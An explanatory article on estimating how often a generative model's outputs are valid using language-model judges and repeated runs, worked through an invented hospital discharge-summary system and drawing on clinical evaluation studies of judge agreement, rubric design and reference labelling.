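# Using language-model judges and repeated runs to estimate how often a generative model's outputs are valid, with clinical validation as the test case

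## Cases, runs, judges and the rate being estimated

A large language model is a program that has learned the statistics of a huge body of text and writes new text in reply to a prompt. Hospitals and researchers now use these models to draft discharge summaries, answer patients' questions and suggest diagnoses, so they need to find out how often the outputs are fit to use. Evaluators can have a second language model, called a "judge", grade the first model's outputs. They can also run the first model several times on the same input and measure how much the outputs differ. Many evaluations do both and report a single percentage of valid outputs. The accuracy of that percentage depends on the mistakes the judge makes and on what the evaluators repeated.

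In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning from a model and keeps the answer that most of them reach. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade chatbots' answers to the open-ended questions of their benchmark MT-Bench, and the name "LLM-as-a-judge" spread from their paper. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes G-Eval, a more structured procedure published a few months before Zheng's paper. In G-Eval, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 first wrote steps for applying each criterion and then filled in a form with ratings. The final score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. On a set of summaries, these scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.51 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

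### Why not compare texts, or ask doctors?

The older way to grade generated text is to compare it with a reference text that a person wrote. BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known measures, count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. They fail easily on clinical language, because two correct sentences about the same finding may have no words in common. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) gives the example of "blunted costophrenic angle" and "trace pleural effusion", which radiologists can both use to report a little fluid around the lung. Seven models' radiology reports all had BLEU scores below 0.03 on a scale that runs to 1. Some of those reports may well have been bad, but the score cannot distinguish a bad report from a correct one that is worded differently. A report can also score well while contradicting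 the reference, because "evidence of pneumonia" and "no evidence of pneumonia" differ by a single word.

Suppose a better measure could match meanings perfectly. For discharge summaries the reference would still be a poor target, as Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, found with 200 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified patient records. They used the model GPT-OSS 120B to split the physicians' own summaries into 33,522 separate facts and to look for each fact in the notes that a drafting system would receive. Only 18.8% had support there. Much of the rest may reflect decisions at discharge, conversations with the patient or follow-up plans that nobody had yet written down. A system that reproduced every supported fact would therefore match less than a fifth of the reference. BLEU and ROUGE scores also tracked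 agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones. (The 18.8% is itself a language model's count, and would be too low if GPT-OSS overlooked support that was there.)

Clinicians can judge an output's content regardless of its wording, but this takes a lot of their time. Genovese and colleagues cite a project in which three clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital narratives against patients' records, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement. In another study they describe, physicians took around ten minutes to grade one summary, while a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini took 22 seconds. At ten minutes each, 1,000 summaries would take a physician about 167 hours. Five runs per patient would take more than 830 hours, and the grading would have to be repeated after any major change to the system. The usual compromise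 is to have the judge grade everything and clinicians label a smaller set to check the judge's accuracy.

### From a patient record to a verdict

From here on, we use an invented example of a hospital system that reads a patient's record and drafts the discharge summary. A *case* is a single input to the system, here one patient's record. A *run* is one complete draft, and repeated runs use the same record and settings. The judge reads a draft together with a *rubric*, the written criteria for a valid summary, and returns a *verdict*. In this example the verdict is pass or fail, but other studies ask the judge for a score from 1 to 5 or for the better of two texts.

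The *reference standard* for checking the judge's verdicts is the set of labels that clinicians give to the same outputs. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a Mayo Clinic study by Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), describes a careful way to produce these labels. Two physicians classified each answer from a patient-facing assistant without seeing each other's labels, then discussed their disagreements, bringing in a third physician where necessary.

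Two runs on the same record can differ because each token, a word or part of a word, is chosen at random. At each step the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. After "Condition at discharge:" the candidates might be "stable" at 70% and "good" at 20%, so most runs continue with "stable" and some with "good". All later probabilities depend on the tokens already chosen, so a small early difference can lead to a summary with a different medication list.

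A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the most probable token. Runs on shared servers often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token and every run should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, all with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

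The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draw (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

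Software that keeps the order of addition constant removes this variation. With such software, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers, though in a separate speed test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown, about 34%. Evaluators who rent a model over the internet generally cannot install such software themselves. The judge is also a language model, so its verdicts can vary in the same way. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judge workflows among those that wrongly rely on temperature zero for reproducibility. Reproducibility is also of limited value here, because a system that always writes the same summary will repeat any error in it.

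### The rate, and the judge's version of it

The hospital wants to estimate *aggregate validity*, written θ (theta), which is the true share of outputs that are valid by the reference standard. Each record has its own rate, which is the share of drafts clinicians would accept if the system wrote a very large number from that record. Aggregate validity is the average of those rates over the patients the system will be used for. In the example, θ is 0.80.

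A figure like that lets the hospital expect about 200 invalid summaries in every 1,000, which helps it decide whether to buy the system or how many reviewers to employ. A doctor about to sign one draft learns much less from it, because θ is 0.80 whether the 200 failures fall at random across all patients or all belong to transplant patients whose records the system never handles properly.

θ also depends on whoever supplied the labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human labels as the truth and assume that the labellers either agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Where clinicians share a blind spot, θ contains it.

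The judge gets at θ only through its verdicts, and it makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity* is the share of valid outputs that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of invalid outputs that it fails. (Medical readers may be used to "positive" meaning disease. Here it means a valid output.) The example judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so it passes 90% of the valid summaries and 30% of the invalid ones. For 1,000 summaries that gives:

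| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians say valid | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Clinicians say invalid | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The share that the judge passes, before any correction, is the *raw pass rate*. Valid summaries contribute θ times the sensitivity, and invalid ones contribute (1 − θ) times the chance that the judge wrongly lets them through:

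raw pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78

The judge's figure of 78% is close to the true 80%, but partly by luck. With these error rates, the formula for the raw pass rate simplifies to 0.30 + 0.60 × θ. A system that never wrote a valid summary would still get a raw pass rate of 30%, and a flawless one would get 90%. Lee and colleagues plot the raw pass rate for a judge with exactly these error rates. It is too high whenever θ is below 0.75 and too low whenever θ is above it. The example system's θ happens to be near 0.75, so the error is small. If only half its summaries were valid, the judge would pass 60% of them.

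The 0.60 in that formula is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity known as *Youden's J*. At J = 1 the judge is perfect, and at J = 0 its verdicts carry no information, because it passes valid and invalid outputs equally often. J is also the factor by which the judge shrinks real differences. If the developers improved the system from 80% valid to 90%, a gain of ten points, the raw pass rate would move from 78% to 84%. (Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can run the formula backwards and recover θ.)

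### Error that averages out and error that stays

The gap between 78% and 80% is a *systematic error* because it has the same direction and expected size each time someone repeats the evaluation. *Random error* varies in size and direction between repetitions, and averaging over more observations reduces it.

An evaluation like this has three sources of random variation. The first is the choice of cases, since another month's patients would be easier or harder. The second is the run, since the system might have written a better or worse summary from the same record. The third is the verdict, since the judge might have graded the same summary differently on another occasion. Repeating one of these steps does little to reduce the variation from the others. Ten runs on each of 50 records yield 500 summaries of only 50 patients, and if those patients were unusually simple, all 500 summaries are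 unusually easy to write. The Mayo Clinic study has a milder version of this problem, because its 1,285 interactions came from 112 patients, and one patient's questions probably resemble each other more than they resemble another patient's.

More data can make a wrong answer look certain. Suppose the judge grades 100 summaries for the hospital, each from a different patient. A raw pass rate of 78% then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 86%, which contains the true rate of 80%. With 10,000 summaries, the interval narrows to about 77.2% to 78.8%, which excludes the true rate. Ordinary confidence intervals measure only random error. Averaging ten verdicts from the judge on each summary would make the 78% estimate more precise but no closer to 80%.

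### Right overall, wrong one by one

The table also shows that a judge's pass rate can be within two points of θ even when many of its verdicts are wrong. The judge fails 80 valid summaries and passes 60 invalid ones, so 140 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong. These errors partly cancel, so the number of summaries it passes differs from the number that are valid by only 20. More than a third of the 220 summaries it fails are valid. The 60 invalid summaries it passes are the greater worry if nobody reads them again.

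Real judges, even good ones, also behave this way. In the Mayo Clinic study, the assistant and the judge both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Physicians called 72.2% of the assistant's answers correct, and the judge called 71.1% correct. They disagreed on 85 answers: the judge rejected 50 that physicians had accepted and accepted 35 that physicians had rejected. The judge's figure summarizes the assistant's overall performance well, but using the judge as a filter would have let through 35 of the 357 incorrect answers, nearly one in ten, in a setting where patients ask about fasting and medication before surgery.

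Other judges have done much worse on single texts. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) as judges of German hospital documents. Replacing the expert panel with model judges changed 57.2% of the categories assigned to individual texts and 41.7% of the winners in head-to-head comparisons.

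Researchers usually report agreement of this item-by-item kind, and the plainest measure is the share of outputs on which judge and clinicians give the same label. In the table that is (720 + 140) / 1,000, or 0.86. Some of it would arise by luck, though. Clinicians call 80% of the summaries valid and the judge passes 78%, so if each handed out labels at random in those proportions they would both say "valid" 62.4% of the time (0.80 × 0.78) and both say "invalid" 4.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.22). Agreement by chance is therefore 0.668. *Cohen's kappa* is the part of the remaining distance that the judge covers:

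kappa = (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same calculation on the Mayo Clinic labels, where raw agreement was 93.4%, gives 0.837. Chance agreement depends on how common valid outputs are, so a kappa from one set of outputs may not hold for another, which matters when checking a judge against clinicians.

Kappa in this form suits labels. For scores on a scale, studies often use the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts rather than differences between the raters. If a clinician gives three summaries 2, 3 and 4 points and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1 because the two sets of scores rise together. The simplest intraclass correlation is 0.60 because the judge scores every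 summary one point higher than the clinician does. There are several versions of the intraclass correlation, and one ignores such constant shifts and would give 1 here, so a reader needs to know which version a study used.

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* used the intraclass correlation as its main outcome in comparing judges with physicians on PDSQI-9, a rubric that rates nine qualities of a clinical summary. Genovese and colleagues report a value of 0.818 for the o3-mini judge that used the same rubric and took 22 seconds.

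### How widely clinical researchers use judges

The use of judges in medicine has grown quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies published from January 2023 to February 2026. Seven came out in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 46 in the first two months of 2026. The largest group, 54 studies, concerned clinical decision support such as diagnosis and triage. Another 28 dealt with processing clinical text, including 21 on documentation, the field of the discharge-summary example. Medical question answering accounted for 24 studies, communication with patients or trainees for 22, and other subjects for six.

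OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 of the 134 studies, Google's in 35 and Anthropic's in 27. Many studies used models from more than one company. GPT-4o, the most common judge, was used in 34 studies. It dates from 2024, so a good part of the published evidence describes judges several generations older than the best available at the end of 2026.

Agreement between judges and experts was mostly respectable but varied widely among the studies that measured it. Li and colleagues found raw agreement of 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in ten studies, and correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. These ranges cover only studies that published such figures, and judges that nobody checked may be worse.

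A smaller review, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), examined 49 studies. Human experts took part in validation in 36 of them, with a median of three experts per study, and the other 13 involved none. Some of the 36 did not measure the judge's errors, because their experts only looked over a sample of its verdicts afterwards and did not grade the same outputs themselves.

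## Deciding what to ask the judge

Evaluators can compare a judge with clinicians only if both answer the same question. "Is this summary valid?" is too vague. One clinician will look for factual errors, another will fail a summary for leaving out a pending blood test, and the judge could apply either standard or neither. Evaluators therefore have to decide what information to give the judge, what kind of answer to request and how finely to divide the question.

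### What happens in one judging call

The evaluators' software assembles a prompt, sends it to the judge, extracts the verdict from the reply and stores it. For the discharge-summary system, the prompt would contain the draft, the patient's record, the rubric and instructions for formatting the reply. Some designs add a reference answer, such as a specialist's response to the same question. The judge can find only the errors that these materials reveal. It may notice from the draft alone that two dates contradict each other, but it would need the record to find that the draft lists 50 mg of a medicine when the patient takes 5 mg.

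Hospital records are long, so the software may send the judge only extracts. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checker for hospital summaries that searches the patient's notes and passes at most 50 relevant facts to the judge, a 2024 model called Llama 3.1 70B. The judge's verdicts matched clinicians' labels more often as the number of facts rose from 5 to 50, and the improvement had not levelled off at 50, so some of the errors probably occurred because the search left out facts the judge needed.

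The VeriFact judge had to return one of three labels and a reason in JSON, a format that ordinary software can read. The software let the model choose only tokens that fit the format, but the model still sometimes repeated nonsense until it reached its length limit. The software then sent the prompt again with the temperature 0.1 higher, starting from 0.1 and going up to 1.0 if necessary. If the JSON was malformed, the software sent the reply back to the model with an instruction to repair it. Retries like these are worth logging because a verdict at temperature 0.8 is more random than one at 0.1.

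A judge may also be unable to answer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave their judges three options for each yes-or-no item: met, unmet and cannot assess. Models can favour an option for its position in the list, so the software shuffled the options and logged the random seed, which lets anyone reconstruct the order. The accuracy figures excluded abstentions and unusable replies. This rule is reasonable, but it can overstate the tested system's performance. If the judge passes 780 summaries, fails 170 and cannot assess 50, the raw pass rate is 78% of all summaries but 82% of those with a verdict. The 50 may well come from the longest and messiest records, so the evaluators should report how many summaries the judge could not assess.

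*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the public release of the VeriFact data, is a good example of what to log. It includes the label and explanation for every verdict, the facts the judge received, the search settings and the exact model used. A reader who disagrees with a verdict can therefore check whether the judge misread the evidence or never received it.

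Evaluators can also send the whole rubric at once or make a separate call for each item. Separate calls guard against the halo effect, in which a good impression on one item raises the marks on the others. They multiply the number of requests, but the cost rises by much less. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both methods while comparing language-model judges with "decision models", cheap classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The classifiers could often replace the language models with either method.

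### Scores, choices and passes

A score for each criterion helps developers see what needs work. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had radiologists rate 180 summaries that six language models wrote from Russian patient records. The summaries averaged 4.4 out of 5 for grammar and terminology but only 3.26 for completeness, so a developer would start with the missing content. To estimate θ from such scores, somebody has to decide whether a 3 counts as valid.

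A judge's scores can also depend on the rating scale. One of the judges in that study, Mistral-Small-3.1, rated the completeness of the same summary at 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, although its output listed the same faults each time. With a pass mark at 60% of the maximum, the summary would have passed on the first three scales and failed on the last.

Asking the judge which of two outputs is better suits a choice between two systems, such as whether to replace the current version with a new one. It can't show that either is fit for use, since a version that is valid 30% of the time will beat one that is valid 10% of the time. And when both outputs are acceptable, the choice may come down to taste. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, studied eConsults, in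 which a doctor sends a written question to a specialist. Where the AI's reply and the specialist's agreed in substance, three physicians said which they preferred. One chose the AI's reply in 82% of cases, another in 33% and the third in 12.5%, which leaves no consistent preference for a judge to reproduce. The physicians' agreement, measured by kappa, was −0.12, slightly worse than chance, although this rests on only 11 cases.

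Pass-or-fail verdicts are the natural format for estimating θ and for the buying and staffing decisions that depend on it. They also fit the definitions of sensitivity and specificity without conversion. But a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose each count as one failure unless the rubric also records severity.

### Who writes the items, and for which case

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, breaks the question into many small pass-or-fail items. *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation by Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), describes the design. Each case is a health conversation that ends with a user's message, and physicians wrote criteria specific to that conversation. Each criterion belongs to one of five areas: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. It carries positive points for desirable content or negative points for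 errors or dangers.

case score = points for all criteria met ÷ maximum possible positive points

Suppose a case has three positive criteria, worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and a negative one worth −8 for recommending an unsafe dose. A reply that meets all the positive criteria but recommends an unsafe dose scores (20 − 8) / 20, or 60%. A safe reply that meets only the 10-point criterion scores 50%. The benchmark's main score is the mean over cases, though OpenAI also looked at the worst of several runs on each case.

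To check the grader, OpenAI used 34 general "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 physician judgements on 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. OpenAI scored the grader by *macro F1*. F1 for a label is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of outputs given the label that deserved it, and the share of outputs deserving the label that got it. Macro F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". The invented discharge-summary judge has an F1 of 0.91 on valid summaries and 0.67 on invalid ones, so its macro F1 is 0.79. A judge that passed everything would agree with the clinicians on 80% of summaries, but its macro F1 would be 0.44. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses macro F1 for this reason.

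OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1 from 2025, reached 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building clinical language models, the newer open-weight model Gemma-4-31B reached 0.698 on the same labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three inexpensive judges from 2026 matched the physicians' majority verdict on 70% to 80% of items in a sample of HealthBench. Newer judges have not clearly scored higher on this test. The labels limit how much higher they can score, because the physicians split on 22.5% of the combinations, typically with only two of them voting.

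A judge that matches the physicians on these terms is about as good as one more physician with the same instructions. The check covered only the 34 general criteria, so it provides little evidence about the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Hisada and colleagues found that two Japanese physicians who independently applied such case-specific criteria to the same replies agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51.

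Wording the criteria better may not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgement than on factual ones, but the wording explained only about 1% of the disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the disagreement, most of which remains unexplained.

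Changing the judge also changes the scores. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, the judge in *MeditronFO* gave GPT-OSS 120B a score 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's judge, GPT-4.1, did. HealthBench scores are comparable only if they come from the same judge.

A hospital that borrows another country's rubric may also misjudge many individual outputs, even if it picks the right system. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with a plain Japanese translation of HealthBench and with a version that physicians had adapted to Japanese care by changing details such as emergency numbers, drug names and clinical guidelines. The two versions ranked the models in much the same order, but the verdict differed on 17.7% of the altered criteria, compared with 7.3% when the judge repeated its grading.

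*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time clinicians spend writing a rubric for every case. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each of 823 segments of patient encounters, to test a system that turns recorded consultations into chart notes. For each rubric, a clinician compared three to five of the system's notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted items, typically five. A language model then scored both notes three times against the rubric. The team accepted a rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest.

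With the accepted rubrics, the best note scored a median of 83 points higher than the worst on a 100-point scale. The acceptance test guarantees some gap, however, and only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics that the clinicians created passed it. The study used 1,646 of those. The large gap therefore shows that a language model can apply a well-chosen rubric as its writer intended, but not that clinicians' rubrics usually work at the first attempt. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference" between notes. Canvas Medical, which makes the system that was tested, also paid for the rubrics and employs several of the researchers.

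A clinician's accepted rubric took about 18 minutes to write and cost $29.50, while OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, wrote one for two cents. Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank ten notes per case and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the first four versions of the system, the median tau was 0.47 to 0.57 between two clinicians' rubrics and 0.34 to 0.44 between a clinician's and o3's. For the last three versions, it was lower between clinicians (0.38 to 0.43) than between a clinician and o3 (0.42 to 0.46). Much of the change came from lower agreement between clinicians, because the notes had become so good that most scored near the maximum, which makes any ranking less reliable. Two rubrics can also produce the same ranking using different criteria, so these figures don't establish that o3's rubrics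 check for the same faults as a clinician's.

Other evidence also supports using specific items. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared the rankings of physicians and AI systems that resulted when two patient actors played the same ten scenarios. Narrow items written for each scenario gave more repeatable rankings than several of the broad ratings. But a list of specific items covers only what its writer foresaw, so an invented diagnosis does not lower the score if no item concerns diagnoses.

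### Checking claims or judging the whole

Evaluators don't have to foresee each error if they split the output into parts and check every part. VeriFact splits a summary into sentences or into "atomic claims", simple statements that each assert one thing. The judge marks each one as supported by the record, not supported or not addressed. In one model-written summary, the judge caught an error that a clinician skimming a fluent paragraph could easily miss. It rejected the claim that worsening septic shock had led to the patient's intubation because, according to the notes, staff had intubated the patient for a procedure.

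The team tested the system on hospital summaries of 100 patients, and three clinicians labelled every statement. On model-written summaries, the judge matched the clinicians' final labels for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of atomic claims. Individual clinicians matched one another for 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. The comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority label is less noisy than one clinician's label and because the judge's results came from the best of many settings the team tried on the same patients.

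Most statements in those summaries were supported, but hospitals worry about the unsupported ones. Where at least one clinician chose "not supported", the clinicians agreed with each other only 31% to 34% of the time. Excluding the statements that everyone accepted is bound to lower that figure, but agreement was close to chance even allowing for this. With labels this inconsistent, a high overall percentage is weak evidence that the judge catches unsupported claims. Borisov and colleagues also found their six judges poor at spotting invented content. In one case, a judge missed an invented history of alcohol abuse. In another, a judge wrongly objected to "non-small-cell lung cancer" because the main diagnosis in the record was a general code for lung cancer, although the detailed diagnosis was squamous cell carcinoma, a non-small-cell type.

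Splitting the text into claims can create errors. From a sentence listing several tests and several findings, Llama 3.1 extracted the claim that a heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that scan cannot show. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models differ widely at this step, with Llama 3 producing fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. Claim checking also cannot detect omissions, since a missing allergy leaves no claim to check. It also treats the record as true, including old mistakes that someone copied forward.

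The eConsult study compared claim splitting with a single verdict on the whole reply. GPT-4.1 answered 40 real questions from doctors, and three physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the specialist's. The majority found agreement in exactly half. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 model, compared the whole replies and reached an F1 of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.75 against that majority. Splitting the AI's reply into claims and checking each against the specialist's reply reached an F1 of 0.73 and a kappa of 0.40. With only 40 cases, the margins on kappa are wide (0.47 to 0.90 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.12 to 0.65 for claim splitting), but all four whole-reply judges did better than claim splitting.

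When Wu and colleagues asked the physicians how they had decided, one or two claims had usually settled the matter, such as whether to start a new drug. The splitting method instead gave equal weight to all of the roughly 25 claims in a reply. Nearly half of the claims were details that the specialist had never mentioned, and these counted against the AI's reply even if they were true. VeriFact could check claims against a patient's notes, while this method had only one short reply to check against. The result is therefore good evidence against using the share of supported claims to decide whether two doctors would recommend the same thing, but weak evidence against checking a discharge summary's facts claim by claim.

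Wu and colleagues describe the judge's kappa of 0.75 as comparable to the physicians' 0.69 to 0.90. The physicians' figures are inflated because they compare each physician with a majority that includes the same physician. Kappa was 0.34 to 0.59 between pairs of physicians and 0.55 to 0.65 between DeepSeek R1 and individual physicians.

### How much detail helps

Whether to ask about a whole answer or about each sentence seems to depend on the quality being judged. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. Agreement on correctness, measured by Randolph's kappa, rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.9 for sentences, while agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. A physician can check a fact within one sentence but needs the whole answer to see whether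 a sentence is relevant. Part of the gain on correctness may come from the measure, because nearly every sentence was correct and Randolph's kappa assumes that guessing would produce every label equally often. Agreement on whether an answer warned of risks was low either way, perhaps because the physicians had to imagine what the answer should have said.

The sentence-level instructions helped the physicians more than the judge, GPT-4o from 2024. Its agreement with them on correctness improved when it rated sentences on a three-point scale, but fell when the researchers turned those ratings into a pass or fail for the whole answer and failed any answer with a sentence rated incorrect.

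Rating three sentences per answer gave nearly the same results as rating six, at about half the cost. This is reasonable for comparing systems on average but risky for validating a discharge summary, where the one wrong dose may be in a sentence that was not rated.

Longer instructions can also make a judge worse. Borisov and colleagues gave their six judges, open-weight models of 20 to 33 billion parameters, three versions of each scale, which described no scores, only the lowest and highest scores, or every score. Describing only the lowest and highest scores gave the best overall agreement with radiologists for all six judges, sometimes in a tie, and describing every score was never the best choice. The judges tended to give lower scores with the full description, possibly because they deducted points for any listed detail that was missing.

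These differences are small. For the strongest judge, Kendall's W, a measure of agreement in ranking, was 0.65 with no description, 0.66 with the ends described and 0.62 with everything described. If each figure compares two sets of ratings, the radiologists' consensus and one judge's, unrelated ratings would give a W of 0.5, and 0.66 corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.32. The number of points on the scale made no consistent difference either. Still, other studies give some support to the warning about long instructions. Genovese and colleagues report that worked examples in the prompt lowered GPT-4o's performance on the PDSQI-9 summary rubric, and the team that audited judges on German hospital documents found that detailed rules often worsened scoring. Larger and newer models may cope better, and a hospital can check this by trying short and long instructions on the same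 clinician-labelled summaries.

### From "accurate" to four items

For the hypothetical discharge-summary system, "the summary is accurate" could be split into four pass-or-fail items. The severity labels come from *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, a study in which experts graded the harm of invented facts in cancer summaries as minimal, medium or severe.

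| Item | Example of a failure | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Every medicine, dose and frequency matches the final discharge orders | 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Severe |
| The record supports every diagnosis and procedure in the summary | A heart attack the patient never had | Medium |
| The summary lists every test result still pending at discharge | No mention of a blood culture | Medium |
| The dates of admission, procedures and discharge match the record | Discharge date wrong by a day | Minimal |

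The item on pending results requires the judge to start from the record and look for gaps in the summary, which checking the summary's claims would not do. The severity of leaving out a pending result is debatable, since a forgotten biopsy result could do great harm. The hospital's clinicians should settle such questions before anyone runs the judge.

A summary that fails only on medicines passes three of the four items and scores 75%, as does one that fails only on dates. Averaging over many summaries hides the difference further. Suppose clinicians apply the items to 1,000 summaries and find 60 failures on medicines, 60 on diagnoses, 80 on pending results and 40 on dates, with no summary failing more than one item. The hospital counts a summary as invalid if it has a medium or severe failure, which excludes only the date failures. So 200 summaries are invalid and θ is 0.80, as before. But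 the average item score is 94%, because only 240 of the 4,000 item verdicts are failures.

Now the developers release a version that gets every date right but makes 80 medication errors, the most dangerous kind, instead of 60. Total failures fall to 220 and the average rises to 94.5%, but θ drops to 0.78.

Weighting the items makes the average move in the right direction. With 10 points for medicines, 5 each for diagnoses and pending results, and 1 for dates, it falls from 93.6% to 92.9%. But few readers would guess from a drop of 0.7 percentage points that 20 more patients in every 1,000 are going home with the wrong medication instructions. The hospital would learn more from θ and a separate count of severe failures.

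## Checking the judge against clinicians

Once a hospital has settled its rubric, it needs to know how often the judge applies it as clinicians would. Comparing the judge's verdicts with clinicians' labels can go wrong if the sample is unrepresentative, if something influences the clinicians' labels, or if the evaluators reduce the comparison to a single number that makes the judge look better than it is.

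### Building the reference standard

The sample should come from the intended use. For discharge summaries, that means drafts that the current system wrote from a random selection of recent records, including the long and messy ones. Invented cases are useful for developing the judge's prompt but not for testing the judge. In the study by Collaco and colleagues, two physicians at the Mayo Clinic made up 132 patient questions, some deliberately awkward, and the team used them to refine the prompt. It then froze the prompt and tested the judge on exchanges with real patients. If the team had refined the prompt on those same exchanges, the agreement would partly have measured how well the prompt fitted them.

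A random sample from a good system contains few failures, so evaluators sometimes add more. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, had a senior ophthalmologist and an ophthalmology resident check the same 640 AI answers to questions about eyes. The team added answers that its language-model judges had rated inaccurate until accurate and inaccurate ratings were roughly balanced. They warn that such a sample no longer shows how common errors are.

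Oversampling the outputs that the judge fails also distorts its apparent error rates. The discharge-summary judge passes 780 of 1,000 summaries and fails 220. If clinicians label 200 of the passes and 200 of the fails, the judge's sensitivity in that sample would be 72% on average instead of the true 90%, and its specificity would be 89% instead of 70%. The evaluators can correct this by counting each sampled pass as 3.9 summaries (780/200) and each sampled fail as 1.1 (220/200).

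At least two clinicians, and preferably three or more, should label every output without seeing each other's labels or the judge's verdicts. A clinician who reads a confident "pass" with a list of reasons may well accept it. The clinicians should not have written any of the materials the judge uses. In the ophthalmology study, the senior rater had written the judges' reference answers, so his agreement with the judges is weaker evidence than the resident's.

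The evaluators should measure how well the clinicians agree with each other before anyone discusses the disagreements, and they should keep the original labels. The discussion should cover every disputed output, because if clinicians reconsider only the labels that the judge contradicted, their agreement with the judge can rise but not fall.

The comparison with the judge then needs a separate result for each criterion. A judge might check dates perfectly but overlook most missing test results, and a combined score would hide this.

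### Agreement when failures are rare

Suppose the developers improve the discharge-summary system until only 40 of 1,000 summaries are invalid, and the hospital tries out a new judge:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians say valid | 940 | 20 | 960 |
| Clinicians say invalid | 30 | 10 | 40 |
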